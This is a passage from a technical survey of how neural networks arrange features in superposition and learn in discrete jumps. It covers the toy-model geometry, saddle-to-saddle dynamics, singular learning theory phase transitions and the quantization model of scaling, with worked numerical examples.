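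Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with a second ReLU, applied to h, which removes the freedom to rotate. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss. The best weights stayed in the same configuration over ranges of sparsity, and many neurons represented a single feature. Typical networks were often, but not always, similar to the best one, so this is better evidence about the lowest-loss solution than about what training reliably reaches.

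### A theory of the shapes

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation of why the groups form, which checking polygons one at a time does not provide. The explanation is based on the matrix F = WWᵀ. For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the sum of the squared projections of all the features onto u. When u is Ŵᵢ, this sum is the denominator in the definition of dimensionality.

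Five feature vectors of length 1 can form an equilateral triangle in a plane and an opposed pair on the axis perpendicular to it. F multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the axis by 2. Directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks are its eigenvectors, and the factors are its eigenvalues. In this example, each feature's dimensionality is the reciprocal of its eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for the triangle's features and 1/2 for the pair's. The dimensionalities sum to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions.

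The sum of the Dᵢ cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues show this by giving each feature an upper limit, Wᵢᵀ F⁺ Wᵢ, where F⁺ is the inverse of F on the space that the features span. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Dᵢ cannot exceed this limit and reaches it only if Wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. The limits add up to the number of dimensions in use.

If the dimensionalities add up to exactly m, every feature must be an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so the features fall into groups that do not interfere with one another. Within each group, the squared projections are equal in every direction, which is the even spreading that the counting argument required. To identify a group's shape, Ivanov and colleagues compare the pattern of its inner products with association schemes, a family of highly symmetric patterns from combinatorics.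 They say this covers all the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found.

The theory assumes that networks use up their capacity in this way. Ivanov and colleagues tested this assumption in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and a wide range of sparsity. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout. The small shortfall was largest for the sparsest features, a few of which spread over several groups. A small shortfall limits how common such exceptions can be. If the sum reaches 98% of m, for example, features at least 20% below their individual limits can account for at most a tenth of the capacity.

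A nearly full total is weaker evidence for discrete shapes than it might seem, because a thousand or so random directions in a few dimensions are already spread almost evenly. The dimensionalities of 1,024 random directions in 16 dimensions add up to about 15.8, although the directions form no particular shape. In 512 dimensions, they would add up to only about 340, so the runs with many dimensions are the more informative test.

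A shape need not be discrete even when its vectors' dimensionalities add up to exactly the number of dimensions. For example, four vectors at 0°, 90°, 20° and 110° have dimensionalities that add up to 2, the number of dimensions, but the pair at 20° and 110° can be rotated relative to the other pair without changing that total. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that spreading points evenly singles out only the simplex, the family of shapes in which every point is equally far from every other, such as the opposed pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron. For other shapes, matching an association scheme is an additional condition. They also show that when features are equally sparse, training does not move the groups of a symmetric arrangement, so the arrangement is a fixed point in a limited sense. They suggest but do not prove that training would restore it after a small disturbance.

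### Unequal and correlated features

So far, all the features in the larger networks have been statistically identical. Real features would differ in frequency and importance, and some would tend to occur together.

Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, then varied how often one of them was active. When that feature became more common, the others moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the best arrangement switched abruptly to two opposed pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare feature. Gradient descent often ended in worse solutions in this small network, so the researchers trained each case several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

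The type of shape therefore changes in jumps, while the exact shape changes continuously, so dimensionalities can drift away from exact fractions. Suppose the feature that has become more common has gaps of 80° on either side, the other three gaps are about 67°, and all lengths stay equal. Its dimensionality is then about 0.407, while its two neighbours have 0.394 and the remaining two features 0.403. All five were previously 0.4. Shifts this small would still leave a visible cluster. But if thousands of features each had their own frequency and importance, the clusters around neighbouring fractions such as 2/5 and 3/8 could easily merge, even if every feature still belonged to a recognisable group.

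Correlations between features can change which features a network represents. In another experiment, six features were grouped into three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their values were independent. When the features were sparse, the network arranged them in a hexagon, with the features of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, the two directions of each pair merged into one, which represented the sum of the two features and discarded their difference. Someone inspecting the weights would then have counted three features, although the data contained six. In the densest case, the network did the same as principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which data vary most.

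More generally, networks with enough room placed correlated features at right angles, while networks with less room placed them close together. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, since the ReLU zeroes the negative interference this causes. Correlations can therefore determine which features share a dimension, a choice that is arbitrary when all features are identical. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If real networks behave the same way, their features might look well separated on one kind of text but overlap across all text.

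From the start, Elhage and colleagues cautioned that the geometric structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The experiments with unequal features partly support this caution, because the exact fractions disappeared when the features differed, although the sharp switches between arrangements remained.

### Classifiers and language models

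A similar regularity appears in much larger networks that classify images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, studied networks that kept training after they had stopped making errors on their training examples. In the last layer before the output, the activations for images of the same class moved closer to their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, which is the arrangement of the corners of a regular simplex around its center.

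For C classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). With ten classes, that is −1/9, or an angle of about 96°. The simplex occupies nine dimensions, so each class has a dimensionality of 9/10 under the counting rule. With three classes the simplex is the triangle from the table, and with four it is the tetrahedron.

The simplex in neural collapse spreads the classes as far apart as possible. Unlike the shapes in the toy model, it is not a way of fitting too many features into too little space, because it needs only C − 1 dimensions and the last layer of an image classifier usually has more. Neural collapse also produces only this one shape, whereas the toy model produces several, such as pairs, triangles and pentagons. The activations in neural collapse have gaps between them, since they gather into C separate clusters on the training data. In the toy model, only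 the weights form discrete configurations, and the activations can still vary continuously.

A language model cannot reproduce this shape for its whole vocabulary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a simplex with that many corners would need 50,256 dimensions, but the smallest GPT-2 has 768. The same text can also continue in many ways, so a language model cannot reach zero error on its training text as an image classifier can. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, nevertheless found that small language models moved towards some properties of neural collapse with larger size and longer training. This trend towards more regular geometry falls well short of a fixed set of shapes.

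It is hard to look for the toy model's fractions in a language model because the denominator of D sums over all the model's features, and nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers could use the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, but they choose the size of its dictionary. With 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions, the average dimensionality cannot exceed 1/8, and doubling the dictionary would lower this limit to 1/16. Any clusters might therefore reflect the autoencoder as much as the model. The theory of Ivanov and colleagues needs only a weight matrix, but they report that they verified full capacity only in toy models. They also have not directly measured whether the features of real models fall into separate groups as the theory requires.

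Features in language models can also form regular shapes because their meanings are related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish such features from those that share dimensions only to save space. Their example is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues (2024) found arranged in a circle in several language models. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane would each have a dimensionality of 2/7. But the circle reflects the order of the days, so finding that fraction would not show that a shortage of dimensions had forced the features into a polygon.

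## Sudden changes between configurations during training

Training of the toy model ends in one of its discrete configurations. Before that, the loss often stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops quickly, even though gradient descent changes every weight in small steps. The clearest explanation of these drops comes from linear networks, for which researchers can describe parts of training with exact formulas.

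### Learning one mode at a time

Suppose a network multiplies its input first by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct overall factor is s. The loss is ½(s − ab)². Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b changes at the rate a(s − ab). Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, so when both are close to zero, both change slowly even when the output is far from correct.

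If a and b start equal, their product u changes at the rate 2u(s − u). The product follows an S-shaped curve. It grows exponentially at first, reaches s/2 at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), where u₀ is its starting value, and levels off at s.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended this to deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU between them. They used singular value decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are linked. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights already line up with the modes, each mode in a two-layer network follows its own copy of the equation for u.

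For three modes that all start at u₀ = 0.000001, the formula gives these times:

| Singular value | Half learned at | Time from 10% to 90% | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0 |

The loss starts at 10.5, stays near 2.5 from about time 2.2 to 2.8, and stays near 0.5 from about 4.2 to 5.5. Starting training closer to zero lengthens the wait before each rise but not the rise itself, so the curve looks more like a staircase.

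The plateaus are saddles. On the first plateau after the start, the network has learned the strongest mode, and the other two are close to zero. If they were exactly zero, training would stop there, but any small positive value grows exponentially, so the network eventually leaves the plateau. These states are metastable, and only the state with all three modes learned is stable. Each mode can be learned or absent, which gives eight combinations, but training from small initial values passes near only four of them because it learns the modes in order of strength.

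The delay comes from having two layers. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a network with a single layer of weights and uncorrelated inputs, each mode's progress is 1 − e^(−t). Every mode therefore starts improving immediately, with no plateau.

Saxe and his co-authors found that the formula was a good approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights. A nonlinear network learned the same task along similar curves, though they warned that this similarity probably depends on the task. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that a deep linear network with very small starting weights generally passes a sequence of saddles, learning more modes along the way. The paper proves this only for the path from the first saddle to the second. A simulation with four layers and a three-mode target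 showed three plateaus. With large starting weights, a wide network begins close to a solution and far from any saddle, and its loss falls without plateaus.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that a six-layer network learns in stages even with the noise from random batches, although each mode takes longer to learn. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether modes are always learned in sequence when they all influence one another.

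The stages can also merge. Modes with singular values of 1 and 1.05 would be half learned at times 6.9 and 6.6, and each rise takes about two units of time, so the loss would show a single drop. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed networks in which the number of modes grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In the limit of very large networks, the network has learned the modes with singular values above ln(1/ρ)/(2t) by time t, where ρ is the scale of the starting weights. This threshold falls smoothly, so the loss also falls smoothly rather than in separate jumps, even though the network still learns the strongest modes first.

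### Jumps in the toy model

The toy model of superposition can produce the same kind of delay, because it uses the matrix W twice. A simple case has two features in one dimension, with W = [1, −w], zero biases and only one feature active at a time. The network reproduces feature 1 exactly and outputs w²x when feature 2 has the value x, so the loss is proportional to (1 − w²)². The loss has zero slope at w = 0, and w² grows at a rate proportional to w²(1 − w²), so it follows the same S-shaped curve as before.

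The dimensionalities of the two features change with w. At w = 0.1 they are 0.99 and 0.01, at w = 0.5 they are 0.8 and 0.2, and at w = 1 both are 1/2. Over a long training run, feature 1 would appear to jump from a whole dimension to half of one.

Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in a larger network whose features all ended up in opposed pairs. They plotted each feature's dimensionality during training and found that some features jumped between values and swapped places. The loss fell at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They called the jumps "energy level" jumps and suspected that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps.

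In another run, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three dimensions on two sets of three correlated features. Learning went through distinct stages, each with its own change in the features' arrangement, and ended in an octahedron with features from different sets opposite each other. Other runs reached the octahedron by different routes. They presented both experiments as striking examples and left a detailed investigation to later work.

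### Weighing fit against complexity

Chen and colleagues investigated such jumps with singular learning theory, which was developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of adjusting a single set of weights to reduce the loss. The learner starts with a distribution called the prior and updates it using the data to get the posterior. A region of weights can receive a large share of the posterior because its best setting fits the data very well, or because it contains many settings that fit fairly well.

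The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight it receives, so the posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. For n samples, it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. The volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. With n samples, only settings within about 1/n of the minimum still matter. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

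In simple cases, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, and each flat direction adds nothing. With six features in two dimensions, the hexagon's only flat direction is rotation, so the other 17 of its 18 directions give λ = 8.5. The pentagon with a silent sixth output has three more flat directions, which leaves 14 and gives λ = 7. The pentagon is therefore simpler, but its loss is 0.06874, compared with 0.04819 for the hexagon.

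The two free energies are equal when 0.02055n = 1.5 ln n, near n = 445. At n = 200, the pentagon's free energy is lower by 3.8, so its posterior probability is about 46 times the hexagon's. At n = 1,000, the hexagon's free energy is lower by 10.2, so its posterior probability is more than 20,000 times the pentagon's. Both configurations exist at every n, but most of the posterior probability moves from the pentagon to the hexagon over a fairly narrow range of n.

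The exact location of the switch is less certain. Chen and colleagues define the probability of the data using half the squared error, but their table lists full squared errors. If n multiplies half the loss, the crossing moves to about 1,010. The formula also leaves out constants. Chen and colleagues estimated these from the prior, which favours small weights and therefore the pentagon, and obtained a crossing at 601.

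| Predicted crossing | No constants | Constants from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,320 |

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior, using ten datasets at each n, and sorted the samples by their number of corners. The samples switched from pentagons to hexagons between n = 600 and n = 700. This matches the published figure of 601, but not the figures with the factor of one half. With that factor, a crossing at 650 would require constants that favour the hexagon by about 3, whereas the estimate favours the pentagon by about 2.8. The true constants could still favour the hexagon by that much, because the estimate omits some contributions, such as how sharply the loss curves around each configuration. The experiment is good evidence for the predicted direction of the switch, but weaker evidence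 for the calculation of where it occurs.

### From sample size to training time

Jumps during training differ from Bayesian transitions, which happen as the sample size n increases and the learner compares all possible weights at each n. During training, n is fixed and gradient descent can only move to nearby weights, so it may never reach the configuration with the lowest free energy. Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 samples, where the posterior favours the hexagon.

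Chen and colleagues saw training move through other configurations from their list. In one sequence, a variant of the square became a pentagon with a silent sixth output, and that output then changed to the feature's average value. The plateaus in the loss matched the calculated losses of these shapes. At each jump, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. They proposed that every jump in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their calculations supported this for most of the jumps they observed and were inconclusive for two.

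However, training can jump to a configuration at a sample size where the posterior still gives more weight to the old one. The pentagon with the average output has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.06180. By the formula with full squared errors, the posterior would give more weight to the pentagon with the silent output until about n = 1,590, yet training moved from the silent output to the average output with 1,000 samples. The theory may still help explain which configurations training visits and in what order, but it does not predict the training step at which a jump occurs.

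Saddle-to-saddle training could also explain why the loss falls while λ rises, since each newly learned mode lowers the loss and fixes more of the weights. For the configurations with the most flat directions, the estimates of λ were sometimes negative, although λ cannot be negative, but their order was still correct. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its link to stages in ordinary training as a conjecture.

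### When neurons line up before they grow

Starting weights can also determine whether a network ends up with discrete features. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to fit five points whose heights alternated between 1 and 0. When the starting weights were small, the network usually joined the points with straight lines. When they were larger, it fit a more complicated curve. Maennel and colleagues also multiplied one set of random starting weights by different factors, and the pieces of the curve looked straight when the factor was 0.1 or less.

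The network's output is a sum of ReLU neurons, each multiplied by an output weight. While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so the error on each training point hardly changes. Meanwhile, each neuron turns towards a direction that depends only on the training points that activate it. There are only finitely many subsets of training points, so the neurons turn towards a finite set of directions.

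For example, suppose there are two training inputs of length 1, at angles of 0° and 120° in a plane, and the correct output for both is 1. A neuron responds to an input less than 90° from its own direction. Among neurons with positive output weights, those between −90° and 30° respond only to the first input and turn towards 0°. Those between 90° and 210° respond only to the second and turn towards 120°. Those between 30° and 90° respond to both and turn towards 60°. These neurons therefore gather around three directions, however many neurons the network has. Neurons between 210° and 270° respond to neither input and do not move.

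The neurons grow large enough to affect the loss only after they have turned. A neuron's input weights and its output weight speed up each other's growth, as a and b did in the linear example. If the weights start large, the errors change before the neurons have time to line up.

Maennel and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights and step size shrink towards zero, training from almost any starting point leads to one of finitely many functions. These functions depend on the training data but not on the size of the network. But the limit is too strict to describe practical training. In some cases with only positive target values, it would leave a network equivalent to a single neuron, which could not fit the data. With small but finite starting weights, other neurons survive and become useful later. The proof also covers only one hidden layer, and experiments on handwritten digits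 only partly matched the idealised behaviour.

Linear networks show the same order of events. Martin and colleagues found that the network's directions line up with the modes while the loss is still at its starting value. The time this alignment takes does not depend on how small the starting weights are, but the wait before the loss falls grows with ln(1/ρ). Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the period when the directions are aligned but the loss has not yet fallen.

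### Abrupt changes in transformers

The formation of induction heads is the best-known abrupt change in language models. Neither of the two heads is much use for this task without the other, so each may slow the other's development at first, much as a and b did when both were small. This is only an analogy, because the formulas for linear networks do not cover attention.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in the training of a small language model. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, and then longer patterns, including some with gaps. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers could not determine what mainly changed in the fifth.

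Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has fitted its training examples. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which the weights moved closer to the final solution well before performance improved. Barak and colleagues found this for parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and Nanda and colleagues for modular arithmetic. Test accuracy in these networks therefore changed suddenly, while a measure based on their weights improved more gradually.

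Naidu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in activations. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, such as binary addition and searching a graph, and used each training example only once, so the models were not moving from memorising to generalising. In six of the tasks, the best loss for a given amount of computation stayed flat or fell slowly, then fell rapidly. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. During the slow phase, the probes could already detect intermediate results, such as the carry bits for early digits in a sum.

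To test whether the models used these features, Naidu and colleagues removed them from the activations. For 16-bit addition, removing the carry bits raised the loss from below 10⁻⁹ to 0.03, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The low starting loss means that this model had already solved the task, so the test shows that the finished model relied on the carry bits, but not that learning them during the plateau caused the later drop. Many early features also became harder to detect after the drop, possibly because the models had switched to other representations.

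The abruptness also depended on the size of the task. When the task was to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, training had separate slow and fast phases for longer lists but not for lists of 8 numbers.

Widely spaced measurements can also make a gradual change look sudden. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 saved versions of Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of training steps. Two measures of how activations change from layer to layer both jumped between steps 256 and 512, which the paper interprets as a phase transition. But that interval is as long as all the training before it, and no measurements were taken inside it. A change spread over 200 steps would therefore look the same as one that took 5. One of the two measures also placed the untrained network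 in the same phase as the trained one, so only the other measure distinguished them.

Some stages are turning points in gradual trends. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) modelled the probabilities that language models give to words, using simpler statistics such as how common each word is and how often it follows the previous four words. The influence of a word's overall frequency first rose sharply, then declined while the influence of the preceding words grew. The two phases are labels for parts of this shift. Their order was consistent across models, but the changes were smaller in smaller models.

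Even a truly sharp drop in the loss can happen without a sharp change in any one component, as Barez and colleagues point out. Suppose a behaviour needs ten components, all improving steadily at the same rate, and its strength is the product of their individual strengths. When each component is at 0.5, the behaviour's strength is only 0.001. At 0.8 it is 0.11, and at 1 it is 1. The behaviour therefore becomes noticeable only after the components are more than halfway to full strength, and nearly 90% of its improvement comes in the last fifth of their progress.

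## Skills learned as separate units: the quantization model

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly as the model or its training data grows, but some of its abilities appear suddenly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed a similar idea into a theory with testable predictions.

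In this theory, a network's knowledge comes in units called quanta, a name borrowed from Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta lower the loss more than others. A well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so its performance depends only on how many it has learned. The theory also assumes that how often each quantum is needed follows a power law, with a few needed very often and many needed rarely.

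### From separate skills to a smooth curve

If we number the quanta from the most used to the least used, the k-th is needed on a fraction pₖ of predictions, where pₖ is proportional to k^(−(1+α)) and α is a positive constant. Dividing by ζ(1+α), the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k, makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that its loss is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

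Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ pₖ ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α))

The last step replaces the sum over the unlearned quanta with an integral, which equals n^(−α)/α. The loss above its floor a therefore falls as n^(−α).

For example, if α = 1, then pₖ is about 0.608/k². The most common skill is needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15%, and the hundredth for about one in 16,000. If the loss is 1 bit when the needed skill is unlearned and zero when it is learned, the average loss is 0.058 bits after the network learns the 10 most common skills and 0.0060 bits after it learns the first 100.

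To turn this into a law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume every quantum takes up the same number of weights. A model with N weights then learns a number of quanta proportional to N, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume the network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn each quantum. With D training examples, the last quantum it learns is the one for which Dpₙ = τ, so n is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

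If α = 1 and τ = 100, a million examples are enough to learn 78 skills, and four million are enough for about 156. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the loss, whereas quadrupling the size of a model with ample data quarters it. The data exponent is smaller because each additional skill is rarer than the last, so collecting 100 examples of it takes more data. The exponent for training time is the same as for data if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/pₖ.

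The exponents for language are much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.083 for six of the Pythia language models. With that exponent, halving the loss above the floor would take about 4,200 times as many weights. The predicted data exponent is 0.077, which is hard to distinguish from 0.083. They also compared size and data exponents from earlier studies and found them too messy to confirm or contradict the theory.

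The power law can hold even when skills are only partly learned. Suppose a network with n fully learned skills also performs every later skill k at a fraction n/k of full strength, and loss falls in proportion to strength. For α = 1, the remaining loss is then about half what it would be if skills were all or nothing, but it still falls as 1/n. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a theory of this kind, in which networks learn subtasks gradually and in parallel. The theory derives a power-law distribution of these subtasks from the structure of the data.

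The same caution applies to a recent success of the theory. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, on four amounts of text, and could repeat the text as often as was helpful. The widely used Chinchilla law adds separate loss terms for limited model size and limited data, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every size. In the experiments, extra data helped larger models more.

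A law that Michaud derived from the quantization model in 2026 allows for this, because in it, size and data jointly limit the number of skills. Its typical error was 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for the Chinchilla law, although it has one fewer adjustable constant. Xu and colleagues lowered the error to 0.0080 by adding a constant for how sharply one limit takes over from the other. These results support the idea that size and data limit the same quantity, but that quantity could just as well grow continuously.

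### Jumps in parity tasks and in language

Showing that skills are discrete requires examining each one separately, so Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 tasks. Each input has 500 control bits, with a single 1 marking the task, followed by 100 random bits. Each task uses its own three of the random bits, and the answer is their parity, meaning whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who knows only two of the three bits can do no better than guess. With α set to 0.4, the most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

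In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different tasks, so the average loss fell smoothly. Networks that were larger or had more training data learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched the theory less well. A task ten times rarer than another took about 6.5 times as long to learn instead of the predicted ten, and the exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of 0.29. Accounting for the faster learning of rare tasks would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may arise because there are only 500 tasks, so the curve steepens as the network learns the last of them and the loss approaches zero.

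Real text lacks this structure. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. If each token depended on a single quantum, its loss should drop at one particular model size. Some tokens behaved this way, but most improved at several sizes, and the losses did not split into a high group and a low group. They suggested that most tokens depend on several quanta, each of which helps a little. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smoothly falling curve. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accepted that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

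The researchers also tried to find quanta inside a model by comparing gradients. If two predictions use the same mechanism, the same changes to the weights should improve both, so their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted them into 400 clusters by gradient similarity.

Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense on inspection. One contained the next number in numerical sequences, whatever that number was. Most clusters involved predicting a single token, but usually for a consistent reason. In a second model, trained on simple stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a" and another contained the comma after phrases such as "All of a sudden".

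Interpretable clusters are weak evidence for discrete skills, because the researchers chose the number of clusters and the method assigned every token to exactly one. The theory also predicts that, on logarithmic scales, cluster size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But on the parity tasks, where the slope was known to be −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. This error is larger than the gap between the predicted and measured slopes for language, so their approximate agreement does little to confirm the theory.

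### Which skill comes next

The original theory orders skills by how useful they are. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add that some skills are harder than others, and that a skill can become easier once a network has learned the skills that make it up. Their example is computing x⁸, which may be hard to learn directly but is easier for a network that can already square a number, because squaring three times gives x⁸.

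The demand for a quantum, p, is the fraction of training examples that require it. Training averages the gradient over all examples, so the push towards the quantum is proportional to ps, where s is the average push from the examples that require it. If the weights have to move a distance d before the quantum works reliably, learning it takes about d/(ηps) steps, where η is the step size. Learning time is therefore proportional to κ/p, where κ = d/s is the quantum's conditional complexity. It is called conditional because it depends on what the network has already learned.

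The inverse ratio, p/κ, is the quantum's priority. Among the quanta whose prerequisites the network already has, the theory predicts that it will next learn the one with the highest priority. For example:

| Skill | Demand | Conditional complexity | Priority | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | None |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | None |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | A |

The network learns B first, although ordering the skills only by how many examples require them would put A before B. It then learns A, which makes C available.

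To test the effect of demand, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 two-bit parity tasks, with the r-th task appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/r. The network learned them all, each with its own sharp drop in loss. Together, these drops produced a much smoother decline in the weighted average loss, with a transition 22.6 times broader than the median for a single task.

Task frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network always learned more frequent tasks first. In four further runs, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies to tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. Frequency therefore had a strong effect, but learning times for tasks of the same formal complexity also differed for other reasons.

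When a task needs two quanta, the theory predicts that its loss will fall in steps. Minniti and colleagues built 32 such tasks. Each combined one private bit with a three-bit parity shared by eight tasks, using the NAND operation, which gives 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. A network that can compute neither input does best by predicting 1 with a probability of 3/4, which gives an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it can compute one input, that input is 0 half the time and the answer is certain. The other half of the time, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. A network that can compute both inputs can reach zero loss.

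In the task Minniti and colleagues examined most closely, the network learned the private bit by step 750 and the shared parity by step 12,550. Between those steps, the loss stayed near 0.5 bits. This result came from a single run, and they point out that it does not show that the network internally computes the two inputs separately.

Learned skills survived most further training, but training could also disturb them. In the same run, the network solved all 32 tasks perfectly at its best point but only 28 at the end of training. In larger experiments, some networks lost tasks they had learned and then recovered them with further training.

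The order of learning also depends on the data. In another experiment, each composite task built on a simpler one. When the composite tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the network never learned a composite task before the simpler task it built on. When they appeared five times as often, it learned 73 of the 96 composite tasks first, which suggests that it learned many of them without using the simpler task. The same set of functions can therefore lead to different quanta, depending on how often each task appears in training.

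### Recovering quanta from a transformer

Minniti and colleagues then looked for quanta in a small three-layer transformer that they had trained on 300 examples to write numbers in English, turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". For each word it predicted, they measured how much the overall training update at each stage helped that prediction. They approximated these measurements with a small number of candidate quanta. Each prediction either uses a candidate or doesn't, and each candidate has a curve showing when the training updates built it.

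This gave 13 candidate quanta, from which the researchers built a second network. They trained it to imitate the changes that the transformer's layers make to the activations, with each quantum switched on or off for each prediction. The second network chose the same next word as the transformer in 84.7% of cases when both received the correct preceding words.

| | Transformer | Recovered network |
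|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 29,196 | 10,432 |
| Individual words correct | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Complete number names correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The recovered network thus preserves most single-word predictions, but it completes far fewer names because one wrong word makes the whole name wrong. On new examples, six of the 13 quanta closely matched a simple description, such as predicting a word for a digit when the number has a hundreds place.

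Restricting the patterns to on or off reduced how much of the variation they explained. The 13 candidates explained 45% to 53% of the variation in the original measurements, depending on the layer. The same number of unrestricted patterns, which can contribute to a prediction by degrees or work against it, explained 75% to 79%. Part of this difference comes from allowing negative effects, so it does not measure the effect of discreteness alone. Still, describing training as separate quanta left out about half of what happened, and much of the rest had a simple structure of another kind.

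The order in which the quanta appeared agreed with the theory. In a finer analysis with more candidates, the rank correlation between learning time and estimated priority was about −0.77. However, Minniti and colleagues estimated complexity from the same training run, by counting the groups of MLP weights involved in the relevant updates. This count only approximates the theoretical quantity, which depends on what the network has already learned.

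### Skills that compete or build on one another

The original theory treats skills as independent, each with its own learning time. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. However, the network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one, and learning the rarer task took far less than ten times as long. They called this the Domino effect.

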